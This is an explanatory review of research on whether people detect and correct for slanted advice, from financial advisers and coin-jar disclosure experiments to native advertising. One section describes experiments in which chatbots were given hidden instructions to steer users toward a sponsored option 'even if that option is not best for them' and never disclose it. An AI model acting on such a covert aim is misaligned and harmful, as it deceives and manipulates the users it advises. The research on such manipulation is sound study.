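# Whether people can detect slant in advice from humans and machines

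## What slant in advice is and what detecting it involves

People take advice about savings, illness, purchases and politics from others who know more than they do, and these advisers often gain more from one answer than from another. Psychologists and economists have long studied how well people cope with such advisers, and researchers now ask the same question about chatbots.

A saver might be choosing between two index funds that track the same market and earn the same return before costs. One charges more and pays the adviser a kickback, so it leaves the saver with less. The adviser can recommend the more expensive fund and keep the payment as long as the fund passes a suitability test for the client. The example comes from the Center for Retirement Research's *Conflicted Financial Advice Hurts IRA Investors* (2015), which also reports a US government estimate that $1.7 trillion of the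 $7 trillion in Americans' individual retirement accounts was in products with this kind of conflict. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, found a similar pattern in convertible bonds. Cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds were on sale at the same time, customers often bought the expensive one, and brokers typically earned twice the fee for selling it.

### Slant, error, disagreement and conflict of interest

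Slant is a systematic tilt of advice in one direction. It may serve the adviser, a sponsor or a cause, or it may flatter a listener who wants to hear that their plan is good. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. For advice, the natural standard is whatever the evidence supports for a particular listener, given what that listener wants. This standard is easy to identify when the choice is between two funds that differ only in cost, but it is harder to identify for most advice.

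Random error has no direction, so an adviser who rates one fund too high and the next too low, with no pattern, gives poor advice without slant. The remedy is to ask more people. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that averaging several estimates usually improves accuracy if the advice is well-intentioned and the estimates are independent. Averaging ten appraisals tends to cancel errors caused by carelessness, but it does not remove a slant the appraisers share because the same seller pays them all.

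Systematic errors amount to slant only if they favour some option, party or conclusion. The reviewer of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, whichever team has the ball. The referee breaks the rules consistently but seems incompetent rather than biased, because the calls favour neither team. Similarly, an adviser who understates every fund's return by the same amount errs systematically without favouring one fund over another, though the error does favour cash over funds.

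Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from slant. Two advisers can read the same figures and recommend different funds because one worries more about a crash, without either being slanted. Listeners are badly placed to judge this because, as Kelly stresses, whom people call biased depends on their own view of the topic. One test is to hold the evidence fixed, move the commission from one fund to the other, and see whether the recommendation changes with it. Clients can almost never run such a test, but experimenters can. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) reports a chatbot experiment with 25 fictional choices, in which the researchers switched the hidden target so that each option was in turn the one to push.

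A conflict of interest is a fact about the adviser's situation. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine, in a 2009 National Academies report, defined it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk to professional judgment. The Association of Health Care Journalists notes in its glossary that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. An adviser who is offered a kickback therefore has a conflict of interest even if they ignore the offer.

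### Hard cases

Suppose the fund that pays the kickback also happens to be the best one for this client. The recommendation is correct, but the adviser would have made it even to a client it harmed. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes, using the example of a survey confined to one city that happens to mirror the whole country. Similarly, slant is a pattern in an adviser's recommendations across clients, and a single recommendation can still be right. A client could correctly accuse this adviser of slant but wrongly conclude that the fund is a bad choice, so researchers have to decide in advance whether they are scoring judgments of the adviser or of the recommendation.

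In the opposite case, an adviser means well but is wrong in the same direction every time. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and found that they typically invested their own money the way they told clients to. They traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their own net returns, about −3% a year, were similar to their clients'. Their advice is slanted because it favors costly funds for client after client, but a client who looked for a bad motive would find none. Asking advisers how they invest their own money wouldn't expose the slant either, because they could truthfully say they follow their own advice. To detect it, a client would need some knowledge of investing.

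Calling such advice slanted is not an accusation. Kelly thinks the word "bias" can also have a neutral sense, as when people speak of a biased coin, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing such a sense.

Advice can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. The chatbot experiment in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* included a choice between two device-protection plans, each $12 a month. Aster has a lower deductible (the part of a repair bill that the customer pays), $75 against $125, and repairs take two days instead of five. Only Boreal covers liquid damage. An adviser could praise Aster's deductible and quick repairs to someone who works with a coffee cup beside the laptop, and never mention liquids. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression,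 and distinguishes it from stating falsehoods and from passively leaving things out. This adviser would be both paltering and omitting. The advice is slanted because the facts it includes all favor Aster, and the listener could not detect that by checking whether each statement is true without also knowing what was left out.

### Noticing, sizing up, discounting and reporting

"Detecting" slant can mean several things, which studies often don't distinguish. A listener may notice slant, meaning they come to believe that a piece of advice is slanted. They may identify its direction and size. They may discount it, adjusting their own judgment to offset it. They may also report it to a regulator or a company, or on a researcher's questionnaire.

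People can notice slant in advice without being able to identify its direction or size. A client can leave a meeting sure that something was off but unable to say which product the adviser was pushing. Failing to notice any slant may be the bigger problem in practice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that steered shoppers toward sponsored products, low detection scores came mainly from people who noticed no bias, and much less from people who noticed it but could not name the product. Even someone who knows about an adviser's kickback, and therefore which way the advice leans, cannot tell from that whether the adviser shaded a forecast by one percent or by thirty.

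Knowing about an influence does not reliably undo it. In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke surveyed attempts to forewarn people about biasing information. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), they describe seemingly contradictory results. Awareness removed the effect in some studies, but people corrected too little in others.

People can also discount slanted advice without noticing the slant, because they give most advice, even honest advice, less weight than their own first opinion. And many people who notice a slant and correct for it never tell anyone. They buy the cheaper fund and find another adviser. Silence from clients therefore doesn't show how many of them noticed the slant.

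### Measuring whether people notice

Suppose an experimenter shows people many recommendations, some slanted and some not, and asks after each one whether it was slanted. The hit rate, H, is the share of slanted recommendations that people call slanted. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unslanted recommendations that they call slanted. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard account of what produces these two rates. When that account is applied to advice, each recommendation arouses some suspicion, which varies from case to case but is higher on average when the slant is real. People say "slanted" when their suspicion passes a threshold.

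That threshold is the criterion, c. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that slanted and unslanted advice arouse, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell slanted from unslanted advice at all. The value of c is positive if the listener is reluctant to call advice slanted and negative if the listener is ready to.

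If a hypothetical group calls 30% of slanted recommendations and 10% of unslanted ones slanted, d′ is −0.52 − (−1.28), or about 0.76, and c is about 0.90. The positive d′ means these people have some ability to tell the difference, and the positive c means they are reluctant to call a recommendation slanted.

How far to trust the group's accusations also depends on how common slant is. Suppose 1,000 advisers each make one recommendation, and one adviser in 20 is slanted. The group catches 15 of the 50 slanted advisers and wrongly accuses 95 of the 950 honest ones, so 15 of its 110 accusations, or about 14%, are correct.

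Now give the same group a general warning that advisers cannot be trusted, and suppose that it makes people more suspicious of everybody without teaching them what to look for. The figures might change like this:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 44% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 18% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Correct accusations, per 1,000 recommendations | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 193 (11%) |

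After the warning, people catch nearly 50% more of the slanted advisers. But they are no better at telling slanted advisers from honest ones, and a larger share of their accusations now falls on honest advisers. The hit rate alone would therefore make the warning look like a success.

Confusing sensitivity with criterion causes practical problems in other fields. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, which calls for a different remedy than a loss of sensitivity would. Similarly, jury instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can tell the guilty from the innocent.

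A study in which every participant receives slanted advice cannot measure sensitivity, however large it is. Suppose 30% of participants call the advice slanted. If 30% would also call honest advice slanted, d′ is 0 and the accusations carry no information. If only 1% would, d′ is 1.80, which is reasonably good. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a comparison group that receives unslanted advice and answers the same question.

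Even with the comparison group, d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of advice. Researchers can test this with graded ratings of suspicion, but not with yes-or-no answers. Alternatively, they can present two recommendations together and ask participants which one is slanted. This removes the criterion, but in ordinary life advice tends to come one piece at a time. When each participant meets only one adviser, d′ describes the group. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling people in this way only if they are similar in both sensitivity and criterion.

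### Measuring how far people discount

For discounting, the usual measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes a numerical estimate, hears the adviser's figure and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.32 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions, and 0.48 for those suggesting high quality.

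People may give advice little weight without having detected any slant in it. Suppose a buyer thinks a painting is worth $200, and a dealer who believes it is worth $250 says $300. If the buyer gives the dealer's figure a weight of 0.37, the buyer's estimate rises to $237. Honest advice at the same weight would have raised it to $218.50, so the exaggeration added $18.50 even though the buyer disregarded most of the dealer's advice. To find out whether people discount a slant, researchers need to compare the weight people give a figure from an adviser with a stake with the weight they give the same figure from an adviser without one.

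The correct response to slant can look irrational on this measure. Suppose the buyer starts at $280, the dealer says $300, and the buyer knows that the dealer adds $50. The buyer infers that the dealer's real opinion is $250 and comes down to about $269. Because the buyer moved away from the stated advice, the weight is negative, below −0.5. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare in ordinary studies, perhaps under 5% of cases according to a review that *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites. The formula also fails when an adviser repeats the listener's own opinion, because the advice then equals the listener's first estimate and the denominator is zero.

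### Chatbots, their instructions and user feedback

A language model is a program that has learned to continue any text it receives by training on a very large body of text. A chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further for conversation. Many businesses build products on a developer's model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these businesses operators. An operator can write instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives along with the user's messages. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see these instructions. It also tells Claude to generally follow even odd instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, but it gives users some protections that operators cannot override.

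A chatbot can acquire a hidden aim this way, an objective that the person it advises does not know about. In the Aster case, the instructions told the chatbot to recommend Aster to users "even if that option is not best for them" and never to disclose this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists commercial influence alongside four other hidden incentives, including extracting users' data and making them dependent on the product.

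Outsiders can check more at some companies than at others. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude models, while other laboratories keep theirs private. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise does not cover what other businesses build on its models.

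The feedback a company collects from users consists of ratings, choices between two answers, complaints, and continued use of the product. Complaints about slant come only from users who suspect it and take the trouble to write. Everyone else who keeps using the product still adds to the feedback by doing so.

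## Correcting for an adviser whose interest is known

Listeners have their best chance against slanted advice when they already know what the adviser stands to gain. They can estimate how far that interest has probably moved the advice and adjust for it, without having to notice the slant itself. Economists have a standard model of how a fully rational listener would do this, and experimenters have measured how close people come to it.

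### A rational listener and a biased expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows a quantity that a listener doesn't. The expert sends the listener a message, and the listener then acts on it. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because the listener can't check it and sending it doesn't directly affect either party's payoff. The two want different outcomes, and both know by how much.

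In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) gives a simple version in which an expert advises a listener about a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants their estimate to be as close as possible to the truth, while the expert wants it to be somewhat higher. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's estimate and the estimate they would like.

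Precise numbers from a biased expert cannot stay credible. Suppose the expert's bias is 0.1. If the listener believed every number, an expert who knew that the value was 0.5 would say 0.6. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1. The expert would then say 0.7, the listener would subtract 0.2, and so on until the expert reached the maximum of 1.

A vaguer message can. Let the expert say only whether the value is below or above some cutoff x. The listener's best estimate is then the middle of the range, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. An expert whose value falls exactly on the cutoff must have no preference between the two messages, so the estimate this expert would like, x + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

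x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

This gives x = 0.3. The expert can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows that the value is 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3, but the only available lie, "above 0.3", would raise the estimate to 0.65. The truthful message leads to an estimate of 0.15, which is closer to 0.3, so the expert sends it.

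With a bias of 0.1, the expert cannot credibly use a finer set of messages. A larger bias lowers the cutoff, and at 0.25 or more the expert can say nothing credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that advice takes the form of ranges under much more general assumptions, and that under some further conditions the listener does better when the two parties' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

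A rational listener works out which values would have led an expert with this interest to send this message, and uses the average of those values as the estimate. In the example, the listener's estimates average 0.5, the same as the true average, so the expert's interest doesn't push them up. The listener does lose detail, but the average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 for a listener who gets no advice, so ignoring the expert would also be a mistake.

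### Coin jars and house prices

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of an adviser. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, some acting as advisers and the rest as estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. They also knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The estimators read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down an estimate.

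Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the truth, less for larger errors, and nothing if they missed by more than $5. In one of three conditions, advisers earned money on the same scale as the estimators, so both wanted accuracy, and a note on the form explained this. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. Only one of these two conditions included a disclosure of this incentive, printed on the form in large bold type directly under the suggestion. All participants stayed anonymous, and the experimenters paid them for one round drawn at random.

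The jars held $18.16 on average. These are the average results:

| | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
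| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested figures $3.32 above their private estimates when their conflict was hidden, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Cain suggests that advisers may raise their figure in advance because they expect listeners to mark it down (which he calls "strategic exaggeration"), and may also feel entitled to mislead a listener who has been warned ("moral licensing"). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

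The evidence about the estimators is less clear. Their errors grew significantly with disclosure, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and the rise in their average estimate was well short of it. Almost everybody also undervalued the jars. As a result, the average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was nearly correct, although individual estimates were often far too high or too low. An estimator who distrusted the adviser more would often have been further from the truth. Cain therefore rescored the estimates against what advisers with no conflict privately believed the jars were worth. By that standard, disclosure significantly reduced estimators' earnings, from $1.89 to $1.42 a round.

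A second experiment in the dissertation avoided the problem by using something people could value better. Its 261 participants priced four houses near the campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers' suggestions averaged about $204,000 when interests were shared, $236,138 with a hidden conflict and $255,394 with a disclosed one. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, and this time the difference was significant, but they still earned over a third less than estimators whose advisers had a hidden conflict.

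When the conflict was disclosed, the coin advisers' suggestions were $7.68 higher than when interests were shared, and the estimates were $3.93 higher, so estimators removed about 49% of the inflation. They also removed about 49% for the houses. Without disclosure, they removed about 29% for the coins and 41% for the houses. Estimators thus corrected proportionally more with disclosure, but the advisers had inflated their suggestions so much that the estimates still ended up higher than without it.

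Even the 49% need not reflect suspicion, since a listener who gives every adviser a weight of 0.5 removes half of any exaggeration.

### Subtracting a bias and giving advice less weight

A listener can correct for a known interest by subtracting the amount the adviser has probably added, or by paying less attention to the adviser. The two corrections can lead to quite different estimates.

Suppose an adviser thinks a jar holds $17 but says $24. One estimator's own guess is $14 and another's is $20, and both would give an honest adviser's estimate a weight of 0.4.

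| | Own guess $14 | Own guess $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser honestly says $17 | $15.20 | $18.80 |
| Adviser says $24, no correction | $18.00 | $21.60 |
| Subtract $7, then give a weight of 0.4 | $15.20 | $18.80 |
| Subtract nothing, halve the weight to 0.2 | $16.00 | $20.80 |

Subtracting the $7 the adviser added gives each estimator the same figure they would have reached with honest advice. Halving the weight given to the advice works acceptably for the estimator who started at $14, but it leads the one who started at $20 to raise an estimate that should have come down. It also makes less use of what the adviser knows. If the adviser thinks the next jar holds $10 more and again adds $7, an estimator who subtracts the $7 raises their figure by $4, while one who halves the weight raises it by only $2.

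On a graph of estimates against suggestions, subtracting a fixed amount from the advice lowers the whole line without changing its slope, while giving the advice less weight flattens the line. In Cain's plot of the house prices, the line was flatter under disclosure, so the estimators were mainly giving the advice less weight.

That was partly sensible, because the disclosure gave the direction of the adviser's interest but no amount, and advisers differed enormously in how much they added. An estimator given a very high figure had good reason to think that adviser was exaggerating a lot, and to follow the figure less closely. But fully rational estimators would also have lowered their average estimate to what it would have been with honest advice, and these estimators' average was more than $25,000 above that level.

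### Why people correct too little

One explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they considered earlier, even if it is irrelevant. In a demonstration that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses leaned toward the year from their phone number.

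Cain and Don Moore tested whether telling people a source's intent would stop its figure from influencing their answers. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from a person trying to get an artificially high answer, and others that the person wanted a low one. A third group read that the figure was random, and a fourth got a vague warning that its source may have been trying to sway them. The students could win $100 prizes for accuracy. Their answers followed the figures strongly, and what they had read about the source made no significant difference. With four descriptions of the source and two directions, each combination had only about 14 students, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But students who knew that 422 million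 came from someone aiming too high had an obvious reason to go well below it, and the study should have detected a large effect.

Anchoring cannot fully explain the problem, because much conflicted advice contains no number. People may also misunderstand how incentives work. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain (2012), in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, argue that people commonly think of biased advice as deliberate deception, when a payment can also sway professionals who mean well. A patient who is sure that the doctor isn't lying may therefore see nothing to correct. In the coin study, advisers with a conflict privately valued the jars about a dollar higher than advisers without one, which hints at sincere bias, though the difference was not significant. The Canadian financial advisers who bought the same expensive funds as their clients are a clearer example of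 sincere advisers whose advice clients should still have discounted.

Loewenstein and colleagues cite survey research in which patients readily accepted that payments might bias doctors in general but resisted the idea that their own doctor was affected. Some patients may even see a drug company's payments to a doctor as a sign that the doctor is an expert in its drugs.

A listener under pressure to comply may judge the advice correctly and follow it anyway. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports an experiment with 240 members of the public in a truck parked in Pittsburgh. Half of them, the choosers, had to pick one of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A offered prizes such as a $20 Amazon voucher, and die B offered mostly smaller ones. In a pilot study, 98% of people preferred A. An adviser recommended one of the dice on a form that listed all the prizes, handed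 the form to the chooser, and watched the chooser decide.

In the conflict conditions, the adviser got a roll only if the chooser picked B. When the adviser disclosed this, 76% of choosers picked B, compared with 42% when the adviser did not. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, those who got the disclosure trusted the advice less, were less pleased with their choice, and reported more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

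The choosers here could read the prizes for themselves, so nobody was fooled about them. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a request from a beggar, because once both people know what the adviser wants, refusing feels unkind. Loewenstein and colleagues add that refusing after a disclosure can look like accusing the adviser of corruption. In further experiments, Sah and colleagues found that the pressure eased when choosers decided in private, could change their minds later, or heard about the conflict from a third party. Face-to-face pressure therefore explains little about the coin-jar and house experiments, where the participants were anonymous. But it can lead people to follow advice they know is slanted, so following the advice is poor evidence that they missed the slant.

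### Experiments in which people do discount

Listeners did better in other experiments. *Understanding the (Perverse) Effects of Disclosing Conflicts of Interest* (Sah, 2019) reports a replication of the main house-price experiment from the 2011 article. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure led the people they advised to make higher estimates, make larger errors or discount the advice more. But when Sah pooled the replication with the original study, the people advised were financially worse off with disclosure.

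After the replication, the claim about advisers is much better supported than the claim about listeners, though Sah had also found settings in which disclosure made advisers less biased. Listeners did not discount the advice any further, which is not reassuring because they had been explicitly warned and had received worse advice.

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found people who discounted a known interest more than they needed to. In their experiment, 80 business students played consultants and clients. Of two projects, A and B, one was worth $10 to the client and the other nothing, and only the consultant knew which. The client could follow the consultant's recommendation or take a third option worth between $0 and $10, an amount only the client knew. Consultants earned nothing if the client took the third option.

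When consultants earned $8 for either project, clients accepted 81% of recommendations for A. Chung and Harbaugh then paid consultants $10 for A and $5 for B, and told the clients. Consultants recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better, and B in 13% of the cases where A was better. Clients became warier of recommendations for A, which the pay favored, and accepted 45% of them, compared with 77% of recommendations for B.

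How wary should they have been? Both projects were equally likely to be the good one, so the chance that A really was better when a consultant recommended it was

0.87 / (0.87 + 0.41) ≈ 0.68

The recommendation was worth about $6.80, so a client who cared only about average earnings should have taken it whenever the third option was worth less, which was 68% of the time. Clients accepted it only 45% of the time, so they passed up good advice, though some may have disliked the risk of ending up with nothing.

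Clients had more trouble when they didn't know whether the consultant was biased toward A or had equal incentives. Consultants with equal incentives then often recommended B even when A was better, because B looked less suspicious. Clients accepted 72% of recommendations for B, slightly above the best rate of 66%. Chung and Harbaugh caution that they had too little data to be sure clients were really accepting B too often.

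Experiments closer to Crawford and Sobel's model also show listeners allowing for an adviser's known interest. In *The limited value of a second opinion* (Minozzi and Woon, 2019), advisers mostly seemed to add to the true number, and listeners recognised this and adjusted. Listeners learned more from the advice than the theory predicts, but did no better with a second adviser.

People can act on a biased adviser's messages without profiting from them. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) had 74 people play 30 rounds in which a sender saw a target between −100 and 100 and a receiver tried to match it. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 80 above the target in half of the rounds and 40 above it in the others. With a bias of 80, the theory implies that no advice is credible, so the receiver should always choose 0 and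 miss by about 50 on average. Receivers whose senders could send only numbers instead acted on the messages, making choices that averaged roughly 29 points away from 0, but they still missed the target by about 50. With a bias of 40, they missed by about 37, a little better than the 41 or so that the theory implies.

### What separates the experiments

The most important difference is probably how much listeners knew about the interest. Chung and Harbaugh's clients knew the consultant's exact pay for each project, and Minozzi and Woon's receivers knew the size of the bias. The coin and house estimators knew only that the adviser wanted a high number, so they had to guess how much the adviser would inflate it. Minozzi and Woon (2016) kept the senders' interests private in an experiment with two competing senders, and found that exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down.

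Real disclosures tend to be like those in the coin-jar experiment, or vaguer. Cain quotes a standard notice from the broker Charles Schwab, in which the firm warned that it, its staff or its clients "may have" positions in the securities it discussed. A client who read the notice learned neither the direction nor the size of any slant.

The studies also differed in how much practice they gave people. Minozzi and Woon's receivers saw the result of every round, and Chung and Harbaugh analysed only the last five of every ten rounds, to give people time to learn. The coin estimators learned the jars' true values only in the last three of six rounds. They earned slightly less in those rounds than in the first three, but three rounds are too few to show that experience doesn't help.

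The kind of advice may also matter. Chung and Harbaugh's consultants recommended a project, so their clients had no inflated number to anchor on. Clients could also walk away, so a consultant whose recommendation wasn't believable risked earning nothing. Coin advisers had less to lose by aiming high, because the estimator had to write down a figure whatever the advice. This may help explain why biased consultants lied less when clients knew about their bias (41% of the time, against 56% when clients were unsure), while coin advisers exaggerated more. No experiment has varied all these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

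### Small investors and stock analysts

Stock analysts offer a test outside the laboratory. Many work for banks that want business from the companies they rate. Cain cites research in which "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy".

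Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued stock ratings. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did not react to a "buy", and sold after a "hold". In effect, they read every rating as one step worse than its label, which is much closer to subtracting a bias than to ignoring the analyst. They discounted ratings further when the analyst's bank had helped the company sell its shares. Small traders took the labels literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and not reacting to "hold".

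The contrast fits the laboratory results, since professional investors see thousands of ratings and can learn what each label usually means. But the size of a trade is only a rough guide to who made it, and the trading records don't show what small investors knew. Some may have known about the banks' interests and failed to correct for them, while others may not have known that the analyst had an interest.

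## Recognising a motive that nobody announces

Most advisers who stand to gain from their advice don't say so. Listeners have to suspect a motive before they can correct for it, and they may have little to go on besides the advice itself, the adviser's manner and their own experience.

### Knowing how persuasion works

Consumer researchers usually start from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), in which a person facing a sales pitch draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge covers the subject under discussion, such as index funds. Agent knowledge covers the particular persuader, such as how a bank pays its staff. Persuasion knowledge covers what persuaders in general want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and how to respond to them. One kind can partly make up for a lack of another. A client who knows funds well can turn down an expensive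 one without considering the adviser's motives, while knowing that advisers often earn commissions may help a client who knows nothing about funds.

People build persuasion knowledge from dealings with sellers, conversations with friends and family, and media commentary. Children have had less time to do so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on the effects of notices telling people that a sponsor paid for what they are watching or reading. These notices helped adults recognise the content as advertising (an average correlation of 0.30) but hardly helped children and adolescents (0.02).

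Learning about a tactic changes how people interpret it. Suppose a salesperson asks a customer what they do for a living. The customer takes the question as friendliness, until a friend explains that salespeople ask it to find out how much a customer can spend. The next time, the same question sounds like a tactic, and the customer may become guarded and think less of the salesperson. Friestad and Wright call this a "change of meaning".

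The new meaning can be favourable. Someone who knows how shops work may reason that a shop offering full refunds probably sells sound goods. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson report four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could lead people to find a seller more credible. In *Priming Skepticism*, they argue that researchers often prompt persuasion knowledge with material that brings only its sceptical side to mind. Participants may then distrust everybody more, which would change their criterion without improving their sensitivity. The 2021 meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* reports that persuasion knowledge made people resist more and judge marketers less favourably in most studies, but that results varied considerably.

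### Busy customers and idle observers

People who have this knowledge don't always use it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, propose that customers use it only once they infer that a salesperson may have a motive to persuade them. Whether they infer this depends on how easily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

Campbell and Kirmani studied how people judged a salesperson who flattered a customer. Some participants took the customer's role and others observed. The compliment came either before the customer had decided to buy, when the ulterior motive was obvious, or after the purchase, when it was less obvious because the sale was already made. When the motive was obvious, both customers and observers drew on persuasion knowledge in judging the salesperson. When it was less obvious, customers found the salesperson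 more sincere than observers did.

The proposed explanation is that people automatically take a remark at face value, and that reconsidering it in light of the speaker's motives takes effort. Customers have to keep up a conversation and think about a purchase, while observers can give the salesperson their full attention.

Someone who asks for advice in the middle of a task is in the customer's position. A person choosing a protection plan halfway through an order form would probably still notice a blatant sales pitch, but would often miss a motive they have to infer. The same person might well spot it when rereading the conversation a week later.

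These experiments measured how suspicious people were, though, not whether their suspicions were correct. A salesperson who praises a jacket after selling it may really like the jacket, in which case the trusting customers were right and the observers were too cynical.

### Articles paid for by advertisers

Some advertisers pay news sites to run advertisements that look like ordinary articles, a practice called native advertising. These articles give a cleaner test because the researcher knows which ones an advertiser paid for. Usually a small label is the only sign that an article is an advertisement.

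Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two experiments on such articles, varying the wording and position of the label. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, only 17 of the 242 readers in the first experiment (7%) identified the paid article as advertising. In the second, 17% did. The second experiment also tracked readers' eyes, and 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% at the bottom. If the three groups were similar in size, well over half of readers looked at the label, so most of those who saw it still didn't recognise the article as advertising.

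Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most read an article sponsored by Bank of America, "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", on what looked like a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. The researchers then asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. Of those who read the sponsored version, 9% identified the article as advertising. The rate was 3.4% when the label read "partner content", 9.8% for wording such as "sponsored content", and 12.0% for "paid advertisement from" the sponsor.

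About 60 other participants read the same text under a reporter's byline, next to an ordinary advertisement. Two of them, or roughly 3%, also said the whole article was advertising. Readers who saw the label "partner content" were about as likely to say so. Two people are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, but the comparison gives no sign that this label helped anyone.

The question may have led some readers to think only of banner advertisements, so 9% could be too low. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn tested 16 native advertisements from several platforms. On average, 37% of respondents thought they were paid content, compared with 81% for regular advertisements. But outside a study, nobody asks readers whether an article is paid for. The same difficulty arises with advertising inside chatbot answers.

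Readers who recognised the Bank of America article rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. This fits the idea of a change of meaning. But recognisers also tended to be younger and better educated, so the two groups may have viewed publishers differently to begin with.

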